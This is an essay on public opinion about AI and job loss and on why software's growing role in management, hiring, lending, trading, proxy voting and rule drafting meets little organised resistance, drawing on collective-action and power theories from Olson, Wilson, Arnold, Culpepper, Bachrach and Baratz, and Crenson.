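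Zhang's respondents, by contrast, did not soften their views on trade or immigration when they learned about automation. But they were not a group of displaced workers, so they may not have been wrongly blaming trade or immigration for their own misfortune. If Ladreit is right, automation can change an election without causing any backlash against itself, because the voters it has hurt demand tariffs and border controls instead.

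### Have job fears changed enough in 2026?

Most of these experiments took place when fewer people feared for their own jobs. The polling company Gallup has asked American workers for years whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. The share who do rose from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, and The Star's *Fear of being made obsolete grips college-educated US workers* (2023) attributes nearly all of that increase to college-educated workers. The share slipped to 20% in 2025, then rose to 27% a year later, according to Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.

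Workers aged 18 to 44 are more likely to fear that their job will become obsolete (34%) than older workers (19%), according to Gallup figures that the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported in Chinese. Among all respondents, fear of obsolescence was less common than fear of a benefit cut (33%) but slightly more common than fear of a layoff (24%). Some people must therefore expect technology to overtake their job without expecting to be laid off, perhaps because they think it will take a while.

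Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked about a shorter period and found that American workers, on average, put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%.

These fears make one of Ladreit's explanations less convincing, since it assumed that people feel safe in their own occupation. Golin and Rauh's results give some reason to expect that workers who now see their jobs as more at risk will demand more from the government and take more interest in unions. But almost three quarters of workers still do not share the fear that Gallup measures, and those who do have other worries too.

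In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, nearly all of them left it out of their top two. If the risk of extinction does not make AI a priority for these voters, a higher risk of unemployment may not either. AI had probably become more important to voters by the November midterms, but the exit pollsters asked about AI and data centers together, so their results cannot show how much fear for jobs contributed.

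The fear could still become a partisan issue. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* and found that a sizeable group expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers. This group preferred policies that delay job loss to those that help workers adapt. Opinions already differed by party, and the researchers think politicians could easily exploit that, as Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

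Battiston and colleagues are more doubtful, because the political statements they tested tended to draw people towards the balanced petition and away from the extremes. But a single statement by an invented politician is a weak test, because real parties can repeat a message for years and voters already have loyalties to them.

Anger about lost work may also be about more than money. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. The rest cared most about the work itself, the company of other people or their status. A fifth of workers said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary.

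Workers who expected AI to damage their industry were more likely to think the political system was "rigged", and the link was strongest among those who valued their job for more than the pay. This is a correlation, and it may exist because pessimists expect the worst of both AI and politics. If the fear causes the distrust, compensation will not satisfy many of these workers. They may also be angry at the government rather than at AI companies or their employer.

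### Who turns fear into action?

Parties have so far offered few policies to vote for to workers who fear losing their jobs. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, analysed 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of speeches dealt with AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% concerned investment in AI and its adoption, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensation.

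The radical left pushed hardest for restrictions. Radical-right politicians joined the mainstream right in promoting AI, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely than others to support the radical right. Battiston and colleagues think parties are cautious because nobody yet knows who will win and who will lose, which makes it hard for a party to decide whose side to take.

Politicians who want to act on job fears may need a more tangible target. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders warned in a report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A few months later, as Chueri and Törnberg note, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause the construction of AI data centers. The bill gives people who fear for their jobs something to support alongside people who dislike the noise from data centers, although a pause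 would not stop companies from replacing staff with existing software.

A union can offer frightened workers a more direct remedy. It bargains with an employer who can grant its demands, and it can call a strike if the employer refuses. Hollywood's performers had these advantages in 2023, as well as famous members. Bad news made workers in Golin and Rauh's study more interested in joining a union but no more interested in retraining. Where a workplace has no union, however, someone has to start one before that interest can lead to a strike.

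Fear of job loss alone therefore seems to produce a demand for government action, some signatures and perhaps votes for parties that blame somebody else. Strikes and contract terms have come from workers who already had a union and an employer to confront. The effect of a named victim is harder to judge, because the performers had fame, a union and leverage all at once, and the experiments described layoffs without introducing anyone who lost their job. The experiments also did not test the effect of an organiser. Researchers could do so by giving workers in similar workplaces the same warning about AI, sending union organisers to half of those workplaces, and counting how many people in each group joined or took part in a protest.

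The lack of protest against automated decisions is less unusual than the claim implies if most people who fear for their jobs also do nothing. Job loss and the delegation of decisions both usually happen without organised resistance. The questions to answer are why workers who lose their jobs sometimes find an organiser and an opponent, and whether people subject to automated decisions could find them too.

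## Which decisions have passed to software with little opposition?

Software now draws up work rotas, ranks job applicants, sets credit limits, trades shares and picks tax returns for audit. These changes have led to lawsuits, union bargaining and complaints from staff, but few strikes or street protests. Most people who objected wanted fairer treatment or more information, and few asked for a person to make the decisions again.

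Software often gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. *Algorithmic Management* summarises the sociologist Alex Wood's scale for software that does more than advise. Under conditional automation, a manager has to step in when the system prompts them. Under high automation, the system runs without needing a manager, and under full automation, managers cannot intervene. Software that only makes recommendations falls below this scale, although a recommendation can determine the outcome if nobody has time to check it.

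### Managing employees

Supervisors used to decide who worked which shift, who did which task and who was doing well. Software that takes over some of this work, or helps with it, is known as algorithmic management. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about it. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one such tool. The average was 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and the figure for Japan was 40%. Adoption depended on what the tools were for:

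| Purpose of the tool | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing workers, such as allocating shifts or tasks | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring workers, such as tracking their speed or location | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers, such as setting targets or rewarding performance | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

These figures overstate how much firms have delegated, because the OECD counted software that only collects data about workers. Some of the tools also involve no AI. Tools with serious consequences were rarer. Across the six countries, 23% of firms had software to reward good performance and 14% to sanction poor performance.

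Employees report less algorithmic management than managers do. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which uses survey data from 2024, found that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees in the European Union, allocates tasks to 18% and determines the working hours of 10%. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias et al., 2025), based on a telephone survey of 70,316 people, found that 24% of workers had their working time allocated automatically, more than double Eurofound's figure for working hours. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap, because it is hard to say who determines the hours when software writes the rota and a supervisor can change it.

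People still seem to make most of the serious decisions about staff. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) found that most current tools assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions. Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, found that automated management was more narrowly limited in conventional companies than on platforms such as Uber, which manage drivers through an app. In the conventional companies, managers, engineers, data scientists and workers' representatives negotiated over what the software would do.

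Such negotiations rarely make the news, so press coverage probably understates resistance. The OECD asked managers at firms without these tools why they had not adopted them. Cost was the most common reason in every country, and staff resistance came second in all but the United States. Workers can evidently prevent some delegation without going on strike.

Unions have also bargained over the software. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reports that Uni Europa, a union federation, counts 23 agreements across Europe that mention algorithmic management. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told Desmarais that many unions lack the expertise to negotiate about algorithms or the money to hire experts, and that enforcement of existing agreements is weak. Jarc wants European law to let all workers have algorithmic decisions reviewed.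 This demand goes further than asking for better rotas or fairer ratings, because it concerns who decides. However, 23 agreements are very few for a continent where, by the estimate Desmarais cites, a quarter of workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make.

The managers whose work the software takes over have little reason to lead opposition to it. In the OECD survey, 60% of those using the tools said their decisions had improved, partly because they had more information and more freedom to decide. Their most common worry, which 28% reported, was that nobody was clearly accountable when a decision was wrong.

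Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues argue that people have paid so much attention to possible job losses that they may have neglected a more consequential change in how employers organise, monitor and manage work. The change appears uneven in their data. Only about 2% of workers experience every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management the researchers measured, while 33% use digital tools at work but experience none of these practices. Alessio Bertolini of the Oxford Internet Institute told Desmarais that some form of algorithmic management has existed since the 1990s.

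### Screening job applicants

Software has gone further in hiring, where it can reject an application before any recruiter sees it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in that role from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend".

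On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the model's cutoff for a recommendation. Employers chose which employees to train the model on and whom to interview, and they could have interviewed applicants it had not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues still treat the applications below the cutoff as rejected, because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. The software therefore settled many of the rejections, and people chose among the remaining applicants. Without the software, though, recruiters probably would not have read every application carefully either.

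When many employers buy software from the same supplier, they can all reject the same people. Among applicants who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. In a simulation where everyone applied for every position, it recommended each applicant for at least one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a man who eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same algorithm, which seemed to lower his score because of a mental health condition. Applicants who never learn that the firms share an algorithm see only rejections from different companies.

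The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* is the main evidence that people do organise against such software. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software to employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The court thought it plausible that employers had delegated their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Workday could therefore be liable as the employers' agent.

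In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). A court-approved notice invited people to join by 7 March 2026. The charitable arm of AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, asked to submit arguments supporting the applicants (Law360, *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, 2026). According to HR Dive, Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from practices that look neutral but disadvantage older people. In June, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported that a judge had refused to dismiss the discrimination claims.

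More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, over three times as many as signed the Google petition about layoffs. This is evidence that automated decisions do meet organised opposition. But joining takes little effort and may bring compensation, and the lawyers and the court did the organising.

The applicants' complaint is also about discrimination. If they win, employers could comply with the law and still screen people with software, as long as the model treats older and younger applicants equally. But the case depends on whether anyone delegated a decision. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says recruiters and hiring managers choose whom to reject.

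On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective. It argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday sees this as a reason to doubt that the software harmed them. It also means that applicants cannot tell from a rejection whether software was involved. The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

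The hiring tools in this dispute mostly compare, rank or retrieve applications. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, can do more of a recruiter's job. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, released widely in 2025, searches for candidates, checks them against the recruiter's criteria and drafts messages to them. The recruiter still chooses whom to hire, but from a pool the agent assembled.

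### Lending and trading

Lenders handed many of their decisions to software long before today's AI. A loan officer or branch manager once judged whether an applicant was likely to repay. In the United States, the company Fair Isaac introduced its general credit score in 1989, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced automated underwriting in the mid-1990s. Software can now approve or refuse a routine application and set the interest rate without anyone reading the application. People choose the cut-off scores and deal with unusual cases.

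Some borrowers have objected to credit decisions made by software. In 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that his Apple Card had a credit limit twenty times his wife's. New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination. The couple noticed the difference because they could compare two limits from the same lender, which few borrowers can do.

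A German case dealt more directly with who decides. A person who had been refused a loan challenged Schufa, the country's main credit bureau, which had supplied the score. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bureau therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just by leaving the last step to the lender.

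On stock exchanges, software has largely replaced the brokers and floor traders who used to match buyers with sellers. It decides when to trade, on which exchange and at what price, often within a fraction of a second, and at some funds it also picks the investments. People design the strategies and set limits on losses. Kulveit and colleagues count trading among the few economic choices people have already delegated to algorithms, and they think individual humans still guide most economic activity.

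Automated trading has had its own crises. In May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. Regulators responded with new rules for pausing trading. The loudest public argument came in 2014, after Michael Lewis, in his book *Flash Boys*, accused high-frequency traders of using their speed to profit at other investors' expense. His heroes wanted fairer software rather than a return to the trading floor, and were building a new electronic exchange that slowed every order slightly.

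Large investors also use software to measure risk. BlackRock began building its platform, Aladdin, in the late 1980s and later sold access to other institutions. Aladdin estimates how a portfolio would fare if, for example, interest rates rose, and a portfolio manager decides how to respond. These estimates are advice, but many institutions use the same platform, so an error in its models could affect them all at once. A saver whose pension fund uses Aladdin has no particular decision to complain about.

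### Shareholder votes

Asset managers vote at company meetings on behalf of the people whose money they invest. They vote on matters such as who sits on the board and what the chief executive earns. Because they hold shares in thousands of companies, many of them pay proxy advisers to research the proposals and recommend how to vote. Fortune (2026) reported in January that JPMorgan's asset management business, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, had dropped the two leading advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, and would rely instead on its own AI platform, Proxy IQ.

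JPMorgan's AI platform, Proxy IQ, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, according to Private Banker International. On that description, software has replaced an outside adviser and people at JPMorgan still decide how to vote. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* makes it sound as if AI casts the votes, saying that Proxy IQ will cover "all aspects of the voting process" in the United States. How much the managers decide depends on how often they overrule the software, and with more than 3,000 meetings to cover, they will have little time for most of them.

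The political anger in this case was directed at the advisers. Republican officials attacked ISS and Glass Lewis for their policies on diversity and the environment, and JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, complained of their "undue influence", as Banking Dive notes. Days before the switch became public, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to investigate proxy advisers. These campaigns against human advisers made it easier to hand their work to software.

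The change was also hard for savers to notice. Reporters learned of it from an internal memo. Most people who own shares through a fund had never voted them, because they had already passed that power to an asset manager, so they lost nothing they were used to having when the manager replaced its adviser.

### Public agencies

Tax and welfare offices also began automating decades ago. The US Internal Revenue Service has used a secret formula to score tax returns since the late 1960s, and its staff choose which of the high-scoring returns to audit. In benefit offices, software can check a claim against the eligibility rules or flag it as possible fraud, which caseworkers used to do by reading the file. Officials may still make the final decision, but the software determines whose claims they look at. Some automated welfare systems, such as Australia's Robodebt, have caused national scandals.

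Language models have also made it possible to automate the writing of government rules. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, and its lawyers and specialists can spend months or years on a single rule. At a demonstration for more than 100 staff in December, the presenter said Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing, according to one attendee. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

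Zerzan told colleagues that the department wanted rules that were "good enough," not perfect or even very good. The department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. One employee came away thinking that staff would be left to proofread the AI's drafts.

Whoever drafts a regulation makes many small choices about what it covers, which exceptions it allows and how to justify it. Drafting is still not the same as deciding, because officials have to approve a rule, the White House's regulatory office reviews important ones, and the public can usually comment on a proposal. But a reviewer who sees only a finished draft may never think of the alternatives.

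The employees who objected did so anonymously because they lacked permission to speak publicly. Mike Horton, who had been the department's acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules and warned that people would get hurt. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America pointed out that the government had just lost many of its experts. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), an opinion article, discussed the issue in February.

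These critics were mainly worried about bad rules and the injuries they could cause. A legal objection came closer to the question of authority. Federal rules must rest on reasoned decision-making, and researchers told ProPublica that an agency could breach this requirement by leaving too much to AI. But the known opposition consists of insiders, academics and advocates, and nobody has yet been hurt by a rule they can trace to Gemini.

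The U.S. Department of Transportation's (2026) policy on its own use of AI requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in a final document. The department will delete prompts and outputs after seven days, but staff must save anything that counts as an official record. If they save only the finished draft, it will be hard to tell later which choices came from a person and which from the model.

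The department's plans may be less advanced than its leaders suggest. Two senior federal technology officials doubted Zerzan's claim that the department was leading the government in this area, and one called the claim marketing. But the department's ambitions go beyond drafting. At a government AI summit in January, Justin Ubert of the Federal Transit Administration said many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down. He predicted that humans would eventually be left to oversee "AI-to-AI interactions", which would be much closer to high automation on Wood's scale than anything in the drafting plan. Most of the adoption figures for management and hiring date from 2025 or earlier, so they are little evidence of what agents have changed.

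### Do people know when software decides?

Many people probably do not know when software is involved in decisions about them. Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms in the public sector*, note that citizens often encounter algorithms without being aware of it. They usually cannot opt out when a public agency uses one, and they have no direct contact with the software because officials operate it. Agencies do publish some information. The Department of Transportation, for example, has a public inventory of its AI uses. Such a list can show a person that an agency has a tool, but not whether it affected her own case.

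Employers and unions disagree about how much workers know. In the OECD survey, managers at almost two-thirds of firms said their firm consults workers about algorithmic management. Jarc says employers often introduce new algorithms or performance measures without informing workers or their unions. Both could be right, since the firms that do not consult workers would be enough to produce many complaints.

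The gap between managers' and employees' answers may be another sign that some workers don't know software monitors them. In the four European countries, 67% of managers told the OECD that their firm had monitoring tools, but only 19% of employees across the European Union told Eurofound that a program monitored their performance. The two surveys are hard to compare, however, because a firm can monitor only some of its workers, and the OECD also counted tools that only record working time or location.

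People may know about an algorithm, understand that it makes mistakes and still not object because they trust the organisation using it. Wenzelburger and colleagues asked 2,661 Germans about software that predicts burglaries for the police and software that detects skin cancer. People were more willing to accept the software if they cared about the problem it addressed and trusted the organisation using it. The software's performance, which the researchers varied at random, mattered much less.

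Credit scores are an example of delegation that people know about and mostly tolerate. An American lender that refuses an application has to give its main reasons, and if it relied on a credit score it has to disclose the score. Many people check their scores regularly and try to raise them. Some dispute errors in their records, and campaigners have long criticised the scores as unfair to poorer and minority borrowers. Hardly anyone campaigns for loan officers to make the decision instead, perhaps because people remember or suspect that loan officers used to decide unfairly.

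## Why is a layoff easier to organise against than a transfer of authority?

People who share a loss often fail to act on it together, even when all of them would gain by doing so. Political scientists have explained this partly by how much each person has at stake and how easily they can tell who is responsible. Other explanations are based on the influence businesses and officials have over which questions people argue about. Most of these theories predict more resistance to a layoff than to the delegation of decisions, but they differ on whether publicity could change that.

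### Two losses of $30 million

In a hypothetical case, one lender dismisses 500 loan officers, who lose $60,000 each, while another lender's model overcharges 5 million borrowers by $6 each. Joining a campaign to recover the money takes $50 worth of a person's time and raises the chance of success by one percentage point.

| | Loan officers | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 500 | 5 million |
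| Loss per person | $60,000 | $6 |
| Total loss | $30 million | $30 million |
| Value of joining, per person | $600 | 6 cents |
| Cost of joining, per person | $50 | $50 |
| Cost if everyone joins | $25,000 | $250 million |

An officer who joins comes out $550 ahead on average, while a borrower loses almost the whole $50. This assumes that one borrower in 5 million can raise the chance of success by a full percentage point, which is far too generous. Even if her joining guaranteed victory, she would spend $50 to get $6 back. An officer gains even if she improves the odds by only a tenth of a point.

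If every borrower joined, they would spend $250 million to recover $30 million, so most of them are right not to join. A campaign by 5,000 volunteers would cost only $250,000 and could recover everyone's money, but each volunteer would still give up $50 for a chance at $6.

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that most large groups fail to act on a goal that all their members share, because self-interested people leave the work to others. He made an exception for small groups, and for large ones with "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person takes part. A union has such an incentive when it can make membership a condition of the job.

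In the smallest groups, one member may gain enough to justify doing all the work herself. In somewhat larger ones, people notice whether the others are contributing, and Olson thought the outcome was impossible to predict. In what he called a latent group, nobody notices any one person's contribution, so nobody contributes. The borrowers are a latent group. The officers are probably closer to the middle case, because they know one another and a colleague who misses a meeting may have to explain herself. Each officer would still prefer the others to do the campaigning.

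Somebody also has to find the members, get them to agree and run the organisation. Olson pointed out that a group already organised for another purpose has done this work. The Hollywood unions existed decades before generative AI. The borrowers don't know who the other borrowers are, because only the lender has a list of them.

People who have a lot to lose can also fail to organise when there are too many of them. If a campaign is certain to succeed when everyone joins, and each person contributes an equal share of its chances, joining is worth $120 to one of the 500 officers. If the 121,401 job cuts that employers blamed on AI cost each worker $60,000, joining a campaign of all those workers would be worth about 49 cents to each. This may be one reason the known protests have mostly taken place at single employers. Olson listed white-collar workers, along with consumers and taxpayers, among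 the "forgotten groups" that suffer in silence, so his theory never implied that layoffs in general would cause a backlash.

Olson suggested in a footnote that voting and signing petitions take so little effort that many people don't weigh whether they are worthwhile. That fits the ballot measures against data centers and the 15,000 people who joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. It fits less well with the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, in which only about 3% of respondents signed. People still need a reason to act, even when acting takes little effort.

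### When nobody has lost money

The borrowers in this example had each lost $6, but delegation may leave nobody worse off on the day it happens. If a model approves the same applicants at the same interest rates as the loan officers did, nobody has any money to recover by joining a campaign.

An applicant could still worry that the lender's staff will forget how to judge an application and that she will later lose $3,000 to a mistake nobody there can correct. If she puts the chance of this at one in a hundred, her expected loss is $30. If joining a campaign would make it one percentage point more likely to succeed, joining would be worth 30 cents to her. That is more than the overcharged borrower's 6 cents but still far less than joining would cost.

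The loan applicant may not belong to a group in Olson's sense of people with a common interest. Some applicants will do better under the model and others worse, and nobody can tell in advance which. The dismissed loan officers know where their interests lie.

Olson noted, however, that if people expect a utopia to bring infinite benefits, it could be rational for them to work for it even if they raised its chances by a minuscule amount. A person who expects delegation to end in human extinction might reason the same way about preventing it. But Olson doubted that this was the best way to explain such movements, and few of the voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rank it among their top two issues.

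### Who pays and who gains

Olson concentrated on the people who might organise. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, also considered who would organise against them. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson sent students to study government agencies in the late 1970s because he distrusted economists' theories of regulation, mainly the theory that industries "capture" the agencies meant to regulate them. In the resulting book, he distinguished four kinds of politics by whether a policy's costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse (DeLong, 1982, *Models of Regulation*). The examples below come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

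| Costs | Benefits | Kind of politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group | Telecommunications |
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Entrepreneurial | Closing loopholes |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Client | Rivers and harbors |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian | Welfare increases |

A layoff belongs in the first row, because the lender saves money and a few hundred officers lose their jobs. Both sides have good reason to fight. The model that overcharges borrowers belongs in the third row, because the lender gains a great deal and each borrower loses very little. Wilson's theory predicts that the lender will get its way there with little opposition.

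A law requiring the lender to put people back in charge of its decisions would belong in the second row, because the lender would bear the cost and millions of borrowers would each benefit slightly. Such laws need a political entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of people who will not organise for themselves. Delegation is therefore easy to begin and hard to reverse, even if everyone involved understands it.

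Wilson's *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* (1975) describes how a government program begins because it is popular or because nobody notices it. Its beneficiaries then organise to protect it, while its opponents stay few or disorganised. After the American Civil War, for example, the government paid pensions to soldiers disabled by the war. In 1890, under pressure from veterans' groups, Congress dropped the requirement that the disability come from military service. The Pension Office soon had more than 6,000 officials.

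Wilson was also writing about delegation, though to private groups rather than software. By 1952, more than 75 occupations in the United States required a licence, and people already in the occupation typically decided who got one. In the 1930s, the federal government tried to give whole industries power over their own production and prices. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional, but smaller transfers continued. Wilson thought such transfers could easily escape challenge under the American system, because changing an existing program means overcoming the same obstacles as passing a new law, plus opposition from those who benefit from the program. A private lender usually doesn't even need a new law to start using a model.

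The legal scholar Peter Schuck raised what DeLong calls a crucial difficulty with Wilson's scheme. Often nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. This is common when software takes over decisions. People who expect lending software to make loans cheaper for everyone will see diffuse benefits, and people who expect it to make lenders unaccountable will see diffuse costs. They might disagree for years about which row of the table the change belongs in, and the lender could keep using the model in the meantime.

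### Following the loss back to a decision

A person who causes even a large loss may face little trouble if nobody can connect them to it. R. Douglas Arnold developed this idea in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). He argued that voters can blame a member of Congress for a policy only if they notice an effect, identify the government action that caused it and see what their representative contributed to that action. Arnold called such a policy traceable. Politicians can deliberately prevent voters from tracing a policy to them, for example by leaving an unpopular decision to an agency. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* describes the idea as prominent but rarely tested.

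Arnold was writing about legislators, but people try to trace what happens to them back to an employer or a bank in a similar way. A dismissed loan officer can do this easily because the executive's name is on her dismissal letter.

Each link is weaker when a model refuses a loan applicant. She knows she was refused, but a person might have refused her too, and the letter has a loan officer's name on it. Even an investigator with access to the lender's files might find no decision that gave the model the final say, if the officers gradually stopped reading applications over several months. Nominal human review therefore makes delegation harder to trace, whether or not anyone intended it to.

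Arnold, unlike Olson, thought people could have influence without organising. He wrote that "legislators ignore inattentive publics at their peril" (quoted in Melnick, *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*). Voters who pay no attention to an issue can quickly become angry if an "instigator" tells them what their representative has done, so a careful politician may act beforehand to avoid their anger. Olson accepted a similar point in an appendix he added in 1971. He agreed that politicians looking for votes may do something for consumers or farm labourers who have no lobby, but he still thought it mattered a good deal whether a group was organised.

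The lack of protests against delegation is weak evidence that nobody influences it. A politician could be holding back an agency's plans because she expects voters to object if they find out. But she has less reason to do this if she thinks they will never find out or won't be able to connect her with the result.

### Keeping an issue quiet

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper put more weight on salience, or how much voters care about an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan dealt with hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The managers generally got the rules they wanted while voters paid little attention. Politicians had little to gain from mastering a technical subject, so they relied on the managers' expertise, and journalists often did too. Managers were in a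 weaker position on executive pay, which many voters cared about, because politicians could win support by opposing them.

Much delegation happens through equally technical choices, such as how a bank tests its credit model, or how often a portfolio manager at JPMorgan overrules the firm's AI platform when voting on shares. The people who know most about such questions usually work for the company or its suppliers. They can win the argument without hiding anything if nobody else is interested enough to join it. Culpepper considers this advantage fragile, because a scandal can make voters pay attention and give politicians a reason to stop deferring to the experts.

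Some complaints never become technical arguments. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz wrote in 1962 that a person or group has power to the extent that it creates or reinforces "barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts" (quoted by FutureLearn). Their 1963 paper, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, describes "nondecision-making", in which a community's dominant values, rules and power relations prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide.

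One of their examples is Springdale, a small town that two sociologists had studied. Its school administrators had serious complaints but never raised them, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that most of its leaders were not professionals, and that it traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote. As a result, nobody ever had to turn them down. The staff at the US Department of Transportation who would criticise AI-drafted regulations only anonymously were in a somewhat similar position.

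Bachrach and Baratz also distinguished power from authority. A soldier who halts because a sentry threatens to shoot him is responding to power, while one who halts because he believes soldiers should obey sentries is responding to authority. Authority depends on the belief that someone could give good reasons for the order. When that belief is mistaken, they call the authority "false".

A loan applicant may be responding to false authority in this sense if she accepts a refusal because she assumes the loan officer could justify it. If the officer never read her file, he cannot explain the judgement, though he may be able to repeat any reasons the model supplied. She has no grievance until she finds this out. If she then gives up only because she has no other way to get a loan, the lender is relying on power.

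*Nondecisions and Power*, a critique from 1975, objects that Bachrach and Baratz do not separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. The distinction matters for delegation. If a bank conceals its use of a model, a law could force it to tell applicants. Disclosure would do much less if people already regard lending as a technical matter they have no business questioning.

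### Gary and East Chicago

An issue that never came up is hard to study because there are no votes or speeches to examine. Matthew Crenson dealt with this in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962.

U.S. Steel had founded Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several large companies. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had hardly fought pollution control in Gary. Its executives listened politely to campaigners and avoided taking a side, which left the campaigners with no opponent to argue against. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation for power had been enough to discourage people in Gary, who expected trouble if they threatened its interests and barely raised the subject for years. He then looked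 at interviews with local leaders in 51 American cities and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

The comparison shows that inaction can be informative. Someone who looked only at Gary in the 1950s might have concluded that its residents did not mind the smoke, but people in East Chicago breathed similar air and acted. Another possible explanation is that Gary's residents minded the smoke but cared more about keeping their jobs. The cities may also have differed in ways that had nothing to do with U.S. Steel.

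A similar study of delegation could compare two welfare offices that installed the same software, where claimants challenged it at the first office but ignored it at the second. Researchers would have to find out whether anyone at the second office had wanted to complain and what had stopped them. Air pollution is easier to study this way because Crenson could point to a harm that existed in both cities. If the software didn't leave claimants worse off at either office, the lack of complaints at the second needs no special explanation.

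Steven Lukes argued in *Power* (1974) that power can prevent people from having grievances by shaping what they want and what they think is possible. His argument would apply to people who have grown up with credit scores and cannot imagine any other way to decide who gets a loan. It is very hard to test, because people could be content either because power has shaped their views in this way or because the system works well.

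### How diffuse causes organised anyway

Olson's theory does not easily explain the growth of environmental groups. It suggests that they should have struggled to survive, because clean air benefits everyone, each person gains only a little from stricter rules, and polluting companies have much more at stake. But Melnick (1998) lists figures from 1990 showing that the Sierra Club had grown from 180,000 members to about 553,000 in a decade, and the Natural Resources Defense Council from 42,000 to 125,000.

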